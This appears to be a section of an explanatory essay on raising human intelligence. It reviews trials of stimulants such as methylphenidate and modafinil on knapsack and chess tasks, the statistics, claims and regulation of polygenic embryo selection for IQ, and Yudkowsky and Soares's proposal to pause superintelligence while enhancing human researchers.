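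Some people who take the drugs without a prescription may be treating undiagnosed ADHD, and so may benefit more than trials in healthy volunteers suggest. In *Perceived cognitive performance in off-prescription users of modafinil and methylphenidate*, an online survey, 49 per cent of methylphenidate users and 34 per cent of modafinil users reported symptoms highly consistent with ADHD, compared with 11 per cent of people who took neither.

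### More effort on a harder problem

Most of these studies used short tests of a single ability, such as remembering a list of words. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used the knapsack problem because they wanted a task closer to difficult everyday work. The player sees 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and must pack the most valuable combination that stays under a weight limit. Twelve items allow 4,096 combinations. A natural method is to add items in order of value per unit of weight, but this often misses the best answer, so the player has to search for a better one.

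Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 visited the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. They took a different treatment at each visit, in random order: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil, or a placebo. Neither they nor the researchers knew which one they were taking. Ninety minutes after each dose, they attempted eight knapsack problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

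Participants worked harder when they took methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine. Methylphenidate added about 29 seconds and six moves per attempt, and dextroamphetamine added about 19 seconds and seven moves, where a move is putting an item in the knapsack or taking one out. Modafinil's effects on effort were too small to distinguish from chance. But the drugs did not significantly change how often participants found the best answer, which was about half the time, and the average value of their knapsacks was slightly lower on the drugs. The published coefficient for that loss is −0.003, or about 0.3 per cent if it refers to a share of the best possible value, as it appears to.

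Bowman and colleagues put more weight on a fall in productivity, which they define as the average value gained per move. All three drugs lowered it by as much as making the problem substantially harder would. But part of that fall occurs simply because taking more moves to reach the same value lowers the average. A player who reaches 95 per cent of the best value in 20 moves gains 4.75 percentage points per move. If she takes 26 moves, she gains about 3.65, even if the extra moves were harmless double-checking.

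The first full knapsack each player assembled, before most of the additional moves, is better evidence that thinking got worse. Players on the drugs included fewer items from the best answer in that first knapsack, which suggests that they began less systematically.

The study also found that people who were more productive than average on the placebo tended to be less productive than average on the drugs, and vice versa. If this held up, it would mean the drugs do the most harm to the best thinkers. But the study had only 40 participants, so the individual results are hard to trust. People who responded relatively well to methylphenidate tended to respond relatively badly to dextroamphetamine, even though the two drugs act in similar ways.

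Participants also took standard tests of memory, planning and reaction time, and their scores did not predict how the drugs would affect them on the knapsack problem. This is a reason for caution about the pooled results above, which come largely from such tests.

### Slower chess

In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017) tested the drugs on players who were already skilled at chess. On each of four separate days, 39 men took methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo and played twenty 15-minute games against a program set to match their strength.

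On all three substances, the players thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time. Over all 3,059 games, none of the substances improved their results. When the researchers excluded the games lost on time, leaving 2,876, players scored higher on methylphenidate and modafinil than on the placebo. In a press release from the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), Klaus Lieb, who led the trial, compared the benefit to having the white pieces in every game, or rising from about 5,000th in the world to 3,500th.

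Removing games lost on time can create an apparent benefit where none exists. Suppose a player wins 50 of 100 games on the placebo, loses 47 on the board and loses 3 on time. On the drug, he wins 50, loses 42 on the board and loses 8 on time. Without the time losses, his win rate rises from 52 per cent (50 of 97) to 54 per cent (50 of 92), though he has won no more games. It rises because some difficult games he would have lost anyway are now lost on time and no longer counted. Franke and colleagues also found a benefit when they adjusted for the length of each game, but the drugs affect length too, so this adjustment has a similar weakness.

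The explanation that the drugs encourage more careful thought, and would help in slower games, is still plausible. A trial with longer games could test it. Until someone runs one, the chess result is best read as showing no improvement under the conditions tested.

### Feeling sharper, and the costs

People can feel that a drug is working when it isn't. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* tested a range of doses and found no effect on thinking, but participants reported greater wellbeing. Many had scored near the maximum on the attention tests without the drug, so those tests left little room for improvement. Kay and colleagues cite earlier evidence that strong performers sometimes think they have improved on stimulants when they have not. Personal reports are therefore a poor guide to whether a drug works, and a false sense of improvement could lead someone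 to check her work less on a day when it needs extra checking.

The pooled trials tested single doses, so they provide little evidence about taking a pill every working day. Roberts and colleagues warn that methylphenidate has a high potential for abuse, and that an overdose can cause delirium, paranoia, seizures and heart problems. Modafinil is less toxic, though very large doses can cause anxiety, agitation and tremor. Bowman and colleagues excluded anyone with high blood pressure, a heart condition or a history of psychiatric illness, but a student who buys pills from a friend isn't screened for these.

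Amphetamine is also addictive. Szabadi (2025), in *Functional neuroanatomy of dopaminergic arousal systems*, explains that repeated use changes the brain's reward circuits. A user may need more of the drug for the same effect, feel low without it, and crave it. Szabadi considers modafinil free of this risk because it promotes wakefulness without stimulating reward, while Roberts and colleagues say only that its potential for abuse is lower.

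A person can also come to rely on a stimulant without being addicted. If it makes short nights bearable, she may sleep less and then need the drug to function as well as she once did without it. Kay and colleagues warn that a stimulant's short-term benefits do not remove the long-term harms of lost sleep, which may include depression and the death of neurons.

### The case for enhancement, and the pressure to join in

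In *Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosophers Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) defend enhancement in general, including by drugs, and argue that new methods differ less than people think from old ones such as education, coffee and written notes. In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom (2008) defines cognitive enhancement to include improvements to systems outside the head as well as inside it. By that definition, a drug and a notebook serve the same end, and society should judge each by its risks and benefits.

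Bostrom and Sandberg also argue that better thinking benefits other people as well as the thinker. If every researcher thinks more clearly, for example, other people get better medicines. Standing on tiptoe at a concert is different, because nobody sees any better if everyone does it. Bostrom and Sandberg criticise medical regulation for its focus on disease, which gives companies little reason to test whether a drug helps healthy people. Healthy people may then need a diagnosis to get the drug.

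One reply is that society should judge pills by the same standard as older methods such as sleep, but that sleep looks better on present evidence. A safer and more effective drug could still meet that standard.

Another objection is about authenticity. If a student writes a brilliant essay after taking modafinil, the achievement may belong partly to the drug. But the drug contributes no sentences or arguments, and she still has to know the subject, so she has a stronger claim to the essay than someone who approved a language model's draft. The drug may have supplied some of her interest in the work, but people usually still consider what they write after drinking strong coffee their own.

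The argument about wider benefits is weakest where people compete for a fixed number of places. Suppose a company hires the top 10 per cent of applicants, and a drug raises performance by 0.21 standard deviations. If only one applicant takes it, her chance of being hired rises from 10 to about 14 per cent. If everyone takes it, each applicant's chance is 10 per cent again, and all of them bear the side effects. An average applicant who refuses while all the others take it falls from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. Even a small average effect can therefore put pressure on people who would rather not take the drug.

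People can feel pressure to take these drugs even if the drugs don't work, as long as they believe their rivals benefit. David Coghill, one of the researchers behind the knapsack study, told a conference that his economist colleagues were interested in traders who took such drugs hoping to keep up in a very competitive industry, MDedge reported. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, a review of the debate, describes some scholars who regard enhancement as a social duty, which would make refusal look like a failing. The World Chess Federation, by contrast, introduced an anti-doping code in 2014. Such a code would be harder to enforce in an office, which would have to test its staff continually rather than at a tournament, and an employer who profits from longer hours has little reason to do so.

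### How a drug differs from a machine

A drug has no aims and supplies no content. It cannot suggest a word to T15, show a writer an argument for standardised testing, or tell a doctor that a mole is harmless. The person does all the work herself, so she keeps practising the skill. A single dose usually wears off within hours, and she remains the same person throughout.

Its effect on her aims is subtler. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* reports that methylphenidate makes people less deterred by mental effort. That helps with a tedious task she has good reason to finish. But boredom is sometimes a useful sign that a task isn't worth doing, and a drug that dulls it could leave her content to keep working on a report nobody needs.

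Someone who takes a stimulant to think better has to judge its effect on her thinking with the brain it has altered. A tenant, by contrast, can read a letter that software wrote and strike out a false claim. The stimulant user can refuse the next dose, unless addiction or competition makes that hard. But if today's dose has made her less systematic, she cannot remove that effect and keep the others.

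Drugs might still help people supervise AI. Checking pages of AI output for rare errors is monotonous, and sustained attention is one of the abilities that methylphenidate improved most. But none of these trials tested that kind of work. A reviewer who behaved like the participants in the knapsack study would spend longer on each page without finding more errors, and might believe she was finding more.

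The gains are far too small to keep pace with AI. If an effect of 0.21 standard deviations carried over to IQ, which these trials do not show, it would amount to about three points. A second dose would not add another three, and could take some away. Engineers can improve a model, copy the improvement to every machine that runs it, and then improve it again. Gains from drugs have not compounded in this way. Researchers discovered in 1929 that amphetamine keeps people awake, and nearly a century later its benefit to rested, healthy people is still uncertain. People who want larger and more lasting gains in human intelligence, some because they fear what AI may do, have turned to genetics instead.

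## Choosing embryos for predicted intelligence

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and someone has to choose which to place in the womb first. Doctors once chose by appearance, and later also tested for serious conditions such as Down syndrome. Some companies now also rank embryos by polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. A few of these companies offer a score for intelligence.

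Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus Genomics in New York, announced the company's latest scores, called Vitruvian, on 18 September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), he wrote that AI was rapidly getting smarter and "Now, humanity can too". Some investors in the wider field hope for children brilliant enough to outsmart superintelligent machines, according to a Mother Jones article excerpted by Longreads (2026). Genes that favour intelligence would last for life, while the effects of a dose of methylphenidate wear off.

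### From a few cells to a ranking

Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes most of the procedure. A woman takes hormones for weeks, and a doctor removes her eggs in a minor operation. The clinic fertilises the eggs and grows the embryos. An embryologist then takes a few cells, often only five to ten, from the part of each embryo that will become the placenta, and a laboratory has to read a usable amount of DNA from them. Herasight, a rival of Nucleus, says its software can score embryos without specialised laboratory procedures.

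At each place where people's DNA commonly differs, an embryo has zero, one or two copies of a given variant. The software multiplies the number of copies by a weight for that variant and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here x is the number of copies of a variant and w is the variant's weight. If the weight were 0.01 IQ points, an embryo with two copies would get 0.02 points from the variant. The Nucleus model for intelligence combines about seven million variants, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

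The weights come from studies that compare the DNA and test results of very large numbers of adults. Researchers don't need to know what a variant does in the brain, only whether people who carry it tend to score higher or lower. This makes the method practical, but it also gives weight to some variants that don't affect test results. A variant may be more common in families who are well off for reasons unrelated to their genes, and their children may do better on tests because of the money. Including this variant in a score would help predict differences between families, but it wouldn't help in choosing between two embryos of the same couple.

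Companies therefore need to test their scores on siblings, who differ in their genes but mostly share a family background. Freedom Bunker reports that Nucleus trained its intelligence score on data from about 500,000 people and tested it on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a British research database. The clinic transfers the highest-ranked embryo first and tries the next if the pregnancy fails.

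### The gain from five embryos or ten

A short formula gives the expected gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo instead of an average one:

gain in IQ points = 15 × M(n) × √(v/2)

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points. The variable v is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves v because the genetic variance among full siblings is only about half that of the population. M(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It is about 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten.

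Nucleus claims its score explains about 19 per cent of the variance. Half of that is 0.095, and its square root is about 0.308. Multiplying by 15 gives 4.6 points, which is how much the predictions typically vary among one couple's embryos. The best of ten embryos is then predicted to be 4.6 × 1.54, or about 7.1 points, above the average.

| Share of variance explained | Best of five | Best of ten |
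|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 14% | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 19% | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

Doubling the number of embryos from five to ten adds less than two IQ points at the claimed accuracy, because each additional embryo is less likely to score higher than the best so far. The geneticist Sasha Gusev calculates in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that choosing among ten embryos could add about ten months of schooling, and that adding another ten months would take 1,000 embryos.

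The formula assumes that the parents choose on intelligence alone, that the laboratory reads the DNA correctly, and that a score tested on adults works equally well for children who will grow up decades later. It also assumes that the parents are no more genetically alike than two random people. If clever people tend to marry each other, their children vary less, so choosing among embryos gains less.

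The assumption most likely to fail is that the chosen embryo leads to a birth. Some embryos don't survive freezing or don't implant, and some pregnancies end in miscarriage. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, modelled these losses in two groups of real IVF patients. Using the best score at the time to choose among ten embryos would have gained about three points under ideal conditions, but the patients could expect only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Since gains rise with the square root of the variance the score explains, a score as accurate as Nucleus claims its own is would have raised those figures to roughly 0.9 and 1.6. Couples with many healthy embryos could expect more.

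### How a small gain can sound large

Sadeghi wrote that Vitruvian can "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", but it does not change anyone's DNA, and the expected gain is about half that. According to the company's white paper, as Freedom Bunker reports it, 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, the highest and lowest should each be about 7.1 points from the average. The white paper gives the gain over an average embryo as half the gap, about seven points with ten embryos and five with five.

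The larger number would be right only for parents who would otherwise have picked the lowest-scoring embryo. Parents without a score would in effect choose at random as far as intelligence is concerned, so they could expect an average embryo. They would need about 600 embryos to beat that average by 14.3 points using this score.

The company's subway advertisements also claimed that "IQ is 50% genetic". That figure estimates how much genes contribute to differences between people. It does not measure how well anyone can predict those differences from an embryo. Even with a perfect score that captured all of that 50 per cent, choosing from ten embryos would gain 11.5 IQ points.

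A company can also make a small shift sound large by reporting the chance of crossing a threshold. Turley and colleagues, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, and another team that year studied selection against disease. The Infinitesimal summarises their results as showing that choosing the embryo with the lowest risk could, with some scores, cut relative risk by nearly half. Gusev illustrates how this can mislead with an example in which selecting among ten embryos lowers body mass index by only about one point, but removes almost 45 per cent of obesity cases if obesity is defined as an index above 40. Someone who goes from 41 to 40 no longer counts as a case, but still has nearly all the same health problems.

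The same arithmetic applies to intelligence. On a bell curve, a gain of 5.4 points would reduce a child's chance of an IQ below 70 from about 2.3 per cent to 0.8 per cent. An advertisement could call this a two-thirds reduction in the risk of intellectual disability. But most of the children counted in that reduction would have moved only a few points, from just below 70 to just above it, and the figure would leave out the rare mutations and injuries that cause many severe disabilities.

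### Whether the scores are that accurate

In 2019 Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Cell* that selecting the best of five embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average, and the best of ten about three. The formula gives about the same gains for a genetic score that explains around 4 per cent of the variance in IQ. The formula has not changed, so the claim that selection now gains twice as much depends on companies having far better scores.

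According to Gusev, the best score available when he wrote explained 4.9 per cent of the variation in IQ. He estimated from a large study of siblings that no score of the usual kind could explain more than 14 per cent, however much data it used. Nucleus's 19 per cent is above that ceiling, partly, perhaps, because of how the company measures intelligence. It used the UK Biobank's verbal-numerical reasoning test and adjusted the result for the test's reliability, since the same person can get different marks on different days. If the reliability were 0.6, for example, a score that explained 19 per cent of the variation in underlying ability would explain only about 11 per cent of the variation in actual marks. The same adjustment would raise Gusev's ceiling to about 23 per cent.

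The adjustment is legitimate because parents care about ability, not luck on one test, but it may not explain everything. Nucleus also claims that its score captures about 62 per cent of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. If both of its percentages refer to the same kind of variance, the total common genetic variance would be about 31 per cent, well above even the adjusted ceiling. The estimates are too uncertain for this to prove an error, but it is a good reason to want a test by people with no commercial interest in the result.

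Whether the true figure is closer to 19 or to 4 per cent matters more to parents than the dispute between 14 and 19 per cent, which changes the gain from choosing among ten embryos by only one IQ point.

Herasight advertises a similar advantage for its own intelligence score, CogPGT. Astral Codex Ten, whose author declares a conflict of interest, reports a gain of six to nine points, with six points when parents choose among five embryos. By the formula, that six-point gain would require a score that explains about 24 per cent of the variance. Herasight presents its evidence in a journal article, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, whose subtitle claims "direct, reliable, and portable genetic effects". The company also publicly attacked its competitors' methods and called Nucleus's predictions misleading. Such attacks make it harder for the industry to hide weak results,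 but rivals also have commercial reasons to make them.

Independent judgement of embryo selection is scarce. Astral Codex Ten reports that all sides cited the geneticist Alex Young on how family background can distort polygenic scores, until he revealed that he had been working with Herasight. According to the essay, his endorsement is a sign that the company's products are probably sound. His expertise gives the endorsement some weight, but he is no longer a neutral judge.

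In earlier work using UK Biobank data, Young and his colleagues found that the effects of variants on the intelligence of the people who carry them were negatively correlated, at −0.59, with the effects associated with the same variants in their parents. Gusev doubts that genes really help children while holding them back through their parents, and takes the result as a sign of distortions in the data that nobody understands yet. Testing a score on siblings removes many such distortions, so the result does not refute the companies' figures, but it is a reason for caution about the weights used in the scores.

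Intelligence has no major genetic markers, but thousands of minor ones can add up to a useful prediction. Some criticism of the scores therefore goes too far. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* compares Nucleus to Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, and objects to the lack of major markers. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calls the idea that selection cannot work on traits without major markers "statistically illiterate". The better objection is that the prediction is weak for any one child.

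A rough calculation shows how weakly the score predicts IQ. It assumes that the IQs of full siblings vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and that the score is as good as Nucleus claims. The top-scoring of five embryos would then have the highest IQ less than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. It would have a higher IQ than a sibling picked at random about 64 per cent of the time. Gusev adds, for comparison, that when one person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the results differ by eight points on average.

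### Other traits and other ancestries

Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, so parents who select for intelligence also select for the other traits those variants affect. For example, variants linked to education and IQ are also linked to a higher risk of anorexia. Astral Codex Ten replies that parents whose child got into Harvard would not regret the slight extra risk, and that selection only picks among children the couple could have had anyway. This reply is persuasive if the side effects are small and known, but less so if a company has measured only a few of them.

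On average, the side effects of selecting for intelligence may even be good. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, RiotIQ's summary of an article by Herasight, reports that genetic variants associated with higher intelligence are generally associated with better mental health too. But parents who select for several traits at once should expect a smaller gain in each. If a couple gives equal weight to intelligence and an unrelated health score, the expected gain on each is about 71 per cent of what selecting for it alone would give, so a gain of 7.1 IQ points falls to about five.

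Scores also work best for people of European ancestry, who supplied most of the data. A variant in a score often has no effect of its own but tends to be inherited along with one that does. These patterns differ between populations, so a useful marker in one may be a poor marker in another. According to Herasight, choosing among five embryos cuts the risk of type 2 diabetes by 47 per cent for a European family with no history of the disease, and by 29 per cent for an African one. Nucleus tested its intelligence score on siblings of European ancestry, so the claimed gain of seven points applies only to families of that ancestry.

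### Regulators and professional bodies

In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's watchdog, found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Freedom Bunker quotes the decision, which said the company's evidence "failed to establish the accuracy of identifying the highest-IQ embryo" in a group. The watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could identify that embryo. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which Nucleus would usually fail to pick the cleverest child even at the company's own accuracy figure. Nucleus said it would appeal, and Freedom Bunker had found no ruling by early November.

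Doctors' organisations object to the practice as well as the advertising. In December 2025 the ethics and practice committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic embryo screening is unproven and "should not be used clinically at this time". The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics had found no proven clinical benefit a year earlier, as To Vima's *Μωρά «κατά παραγγελία»* (2025) reports.

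The proof these bodies want would require following children born from selected embryos for many years. Supporters answer that a score that distinguishes between adult siblings should also distinguish between embryos, since an embryo has the same DNA as the adult it would become. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how accurately laboratories can read DNA from a few cells or how much of the predicted gain would remain in clinical practice.

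Neither body's view has the force of law. Futurism reports that parents may screen embryos for IQ in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, which, according to To Vima, allows testing only for fatal or very serious conditions. Martschenko and Trejo argue in Live Science (2026) that there is no agreed standard for when a score is accurate enough to use, that little compels companies to reveal the studies behind their services, and that misleading advertising has few consequences. American parents therefore have to judge the claims themselves, with help from clinics that may offer the test. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, Diana Chavkin, a fertility specialist who offers the test, says that most patients who learn of the option want it.

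### Who can afford it

Nucleus charged $8,999 in late 2025 to analyse up to 20 embryos. Another company, Heliospect Genomics, charged $50,000 to test 100, according to MDLinx's *Increase a baby’s IQ 6+ points by… testing the embryo?*. IVF itself costs about $15,000 in the United States. Emily Klancher Merchant, an associate professor at the University of California, Davis, told the university's magazine that "tech elites" in particular are taking up polygenic selection.

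Astral Codex Ten argues that rich parents already buy tutors and better food, and that new technologies usually get cheaper. Sequencing a genome cost about $100 million in 2000 and now costs around $100. But a couple also needs IVF, whose price has barely fallen in 25 years. Public funding could remove that cost, but the woman would still need weeks of hormones and an operation. If selection came to matter for school places or jobs, women who could conceive without IVF might feel pressure to use it for their children's sake.

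At present the effect on society would be small. IVF accounts for 2 to 3 per cent of American births. If all of those children gained 5.4 IQ points, the average IQ of their generation would rise by about 0.13 points. A small rise in the average has a larger proportional effect on the number of people with very high IQs. A child with a 5.4-point gain would be about two and a half times as likely to have an IQ above 145, though the chance would still be only about one in 300.

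### More embryos, repeated selection and editing

One way to get larger gains is to make many more eggs. Researchers have made eggs from mouse stem cells and hope to do the same with human cells, which might yield a couple hundred embryos. With 500 embryos and a genetic score that explains 19 per cent of the variance in IQ, the best embryo would be about 14 points above average. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* predicts that if today's IVF users alone did this, their children would dominate elite positions in the next generation.

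Repeated selection, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed in 2014, could produce larger gains. A laboratory would take the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. Each round would replace a human generation without anyone being born. If every round added 7.1 points, ten rounds would add 71. The real gain would probably be smaller, because each round leaves less genetic variation to select from, and a score tested on ordinary people may be inaccurate for combinations of genes that no living person has.

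No one can yet take human cells reliably through this whole cycle. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* predicts that doing so will require fundamental advances in biology, and that the first embryos could cost millions of dollars. At that price, many parents might have to share embryos descended from unrelated donors. The paper also notes that people long expected human cloning, which as far as anyone knows has never happened.

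Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so it would not depend on how many embryos a couple had. But unlike selection, it requires knowing which variants affect intelligence. An embryo chosen for a marker linked to higher intelligence usually also carries the nearby variant that causes the effect, even if nobody has identified that variant. Editing the marker alone may do nothing. Each correct edit would also add very little to intelligence, so a large gain would take hundreds of edits. Current methods can make only a few at once and may damage DNA elsewhere. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that making many edits together "may be quite a few years away".

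Law is another barrier. Fortune (2025) reports that embryo editing is illegal in 70 countries or banned through limits on funding, and that a start-up called Preventive has raised $30 million to work on it.

### An enhanced child or a different one

Choosing an embryo for predicted intelligence decides which of several possible people will be born. It doesn't make an existing person more able, so it isn't augmentation or enhancement in that sense. Suppose a couple has five embryos and transfers the fourth because it has the highest score, and a girl is born. If the clinic had chosen by the embryos' appearance, it might have transferred the second, and her sibling would have been born instead of her.

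Editing an embryo is closer to enhancement than selecting one is. If a doctor changed one variant in the second embryo, the result would plausibly be the same child with one difference. This is harder to defend when there are thousands of changes. Repeated selection is not enhancement in this sense, because the final embryo has laboratory ancestors but no earlier, unenhanced self.

Parents cannot justify selection by saying it made their daughter better off, because without it she would probably not be here. She can't easily claim that it wronged her either, as long as her life is worth living. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The choice still matters morally, because parents may have reason to prefer the child with better prospects, and a child's abilities also affect other people.

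It also doesn't settle the question of consent. No child agrees to her own conception, but a selected child may learn that her parents chose her for a particular purpose. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical cancer patient whose mother picked her for pretty eyes without looking at the cancer scores, and someone chosen for intelligence who turns out not to be clever. The second case would be common because the predictions are so imprecise. Parents who have paid $10,000 for a bright child may be slow to accept an ordinary one. The child can later reject the ambitions behind the selection, but she had no say in the selection itself.

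In other ways she would be freer than most users of the technologies described so far. Her intelligence would not depend on a device or prescription, and no company could withdraw it or change how it worked. She would set her own aims as an adult, about two decades after her parents chose the embryo. This independence is also a problem for people who hope that more intelligent children will keep AI under human control. The score predicts her result on a reasoning test, but not whether she will want to restrain powerful machines or build them faster.

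## The proposal to make humans smarter before building superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose stopping the development of superintelligence and raising human intelligence, so that people far smarter than anyone now alive can work out how to build it safely. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They believe that alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it.

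### A halt, then cleverer researchers

*More Was Possible* (2025), a critical review by Clara Collier, reports that the halt Yudkowsky and Soares propose would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes MIRI's position as an immediate ban on all research that makes AI more capable, to be lifted only in a distant future when the prospects look better.

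During the halt, biotechnologists would try to produce researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement. These researchers would then need years or decades to work on alignment. If they too failed to solve it, they might find another way to keep people safe, such as a lasting treaty, according to another page of the supplement, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*.

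Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's AI researchers to alchemists, who could not tell whether they knew how to make gold or just had a theory that felt like knowledge. Such mistakes seldom matter much, because experiments eventually expose them. They argue that with superintelligence, there would be no chance to correct the first serious mistake. They hope that enhanced researchers would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would expect a design to work only when it would. Their example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from little evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it.

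They are less sure about the biology, in which they claim no expertise, and write that "it remains very uncertain whether a plan like this would realistically pan out". They are more confident that the plan deserves much more money than it gets. They also want governments to pursue other options that do not rely on AI, and they invite people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway.

Collier's main objection is to the claim that there will be only one try. That claim makes sense if AI jumps suddenly from harmless to unstoppable. If it improves gradually, ordinary researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems and may not need geniuses. AI has so far passed through many intermediate stages, which favours Collier's view of the pace. But lessons from a model that people can switch off may not apply to one they can't, and Collier herself doubts that the fixes used on small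 models in 2023 would work on much more capable ones.

### How much smarter, and by what means

Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* recounts that the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI before concluding that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. He now works on "human intelligence amplification", his term for making people much smarter by any method. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean. That is an IQ of 205, higher than the 200 that Ashby said no test had ever recorded. Benson-Tilsen estimates that about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally.

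The survey opens with a table comparing the methods, but Benson-Tilsen repeatedly describes its contents as "made-up numbers", so the table records only his guesses. He dismisses stimulants, brain training and language models as far too weak. He favors germline engineering (choosing or changing the DNA that a child inherits), writing, "This is the way that will work."

His estimate starts from a polygenic score that explains about 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, which he rounds down to one ninth. If a laboratory could raise that score by ten standard deviations, through repeated selection or editing, IQ would rise by 10 × √(1/9), or about 3.3 standard deviations. That is 50 points, seven times the gain Nucleus claims for choosing among ten embryos. The estimate assumes that the score still predicts IQ in such unusual genomes.

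A 50-point gain is still less than half of what he wants. If children of average parents gained that much and varied as widely as other people do, about one in 8,000 of them would reach an IQ of 205. This rarity is one reason to want the technology on a large scale. Another, according to Benson-Tilsen, is that qualities such as wisdom and persistence are harder to select for and would have to turn up by chance. He thinks the main obstacle is that a cell needs the right chemical marks on its DNA as well as the right genes. These marks control which genes are active, and nobody yet fully knows how to produce them.

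In March 2026, Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* made the case for funding the field to effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. *FAQ* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026), a later set of answers to critics, asks whether the reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on speeding up amplification. This is a good argument for a neglected field if the field can produce results. One critic replied that removing lead from children's surroundings adds IQ points for less than a dollar each. Benson-Tilsen thought that would be a fantastic use of money if the claim was true, but answered that the same lead can be removed only once and that removing it would not produce geniuses.

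Other critics said that the proposal revives eugenics and that even discussing it drives people away from effective altruism. Benson-Tilsen answered that parents must be free to choose or refuse. His own reason for the work is the danger from AI, but he wants a "motivational firewall" between that reason and what anyone offers to parents, because a supposed benefit to humanity could become an excuse for pressing people to have particular children. The firewall would be hard to maintain if governments came to believe, as he does, that human survival depends on those children.

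### Trusting people with the same kind of brain

Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans come "pre-aligned". They argue that enhanced people would pose no major "human alignment" problem because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. They think an AI trained to sound human does not share these traits with us.

This is persuasive as a comparison between enhanced people and an AI of unknown aims. Someone who has loved a parent and feared death is easier to understand than a system that nobody designed in detail. But von Neumann, whom Yudkowsky and Soares use as a benchmark, favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. When the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, nearly all scored above average and several scored above 130. These cases show that very clever people with normal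 human brains can want terrible things or reason their way to them, though they do not suggest that intelligence makes people worse.

Yudkowsky and Soares attach conditions to their claim, which are that the people should start out visibly altruistic, get smarter only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. An adult volunteer could meet all of these, but an embryo cannot show altruism, and a child made by germline engineering would have her unusual genes from the start. Her makers would have to wait until she grew up to decide whether to trust her. They could give the sensitive work only to the kindest of the enhanced adults, but the others would be just as intelligent and free to work on whatever they liked.

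Her values would also depend on who raised her. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can think of why amplification might increase the risk of human extinction from AI, including some he doesn't believe. ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification and "X-risk" is existential risk.) For instance, parents who used a controversial technology might be unusually reckless, or eager to enlist their children in a cause. The children might be persecuted, or admired so much that they became overconfident. Adults would also find it harder than usual to tell when the children were mistaken or lying.

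A commenter on *New cause area* proposed offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accepted a moral upgrade that would make them more compassionate. No such upgrade exists, and the commenter conceded that it would be hard to say who should define moral improvement. A dictatorship might define it as obedience. Benson-Tilsen says he would oppose any work on a polygenic score for obedience and notes that personality is currently harder to predict than intelligence, but he could not stop others from trying.

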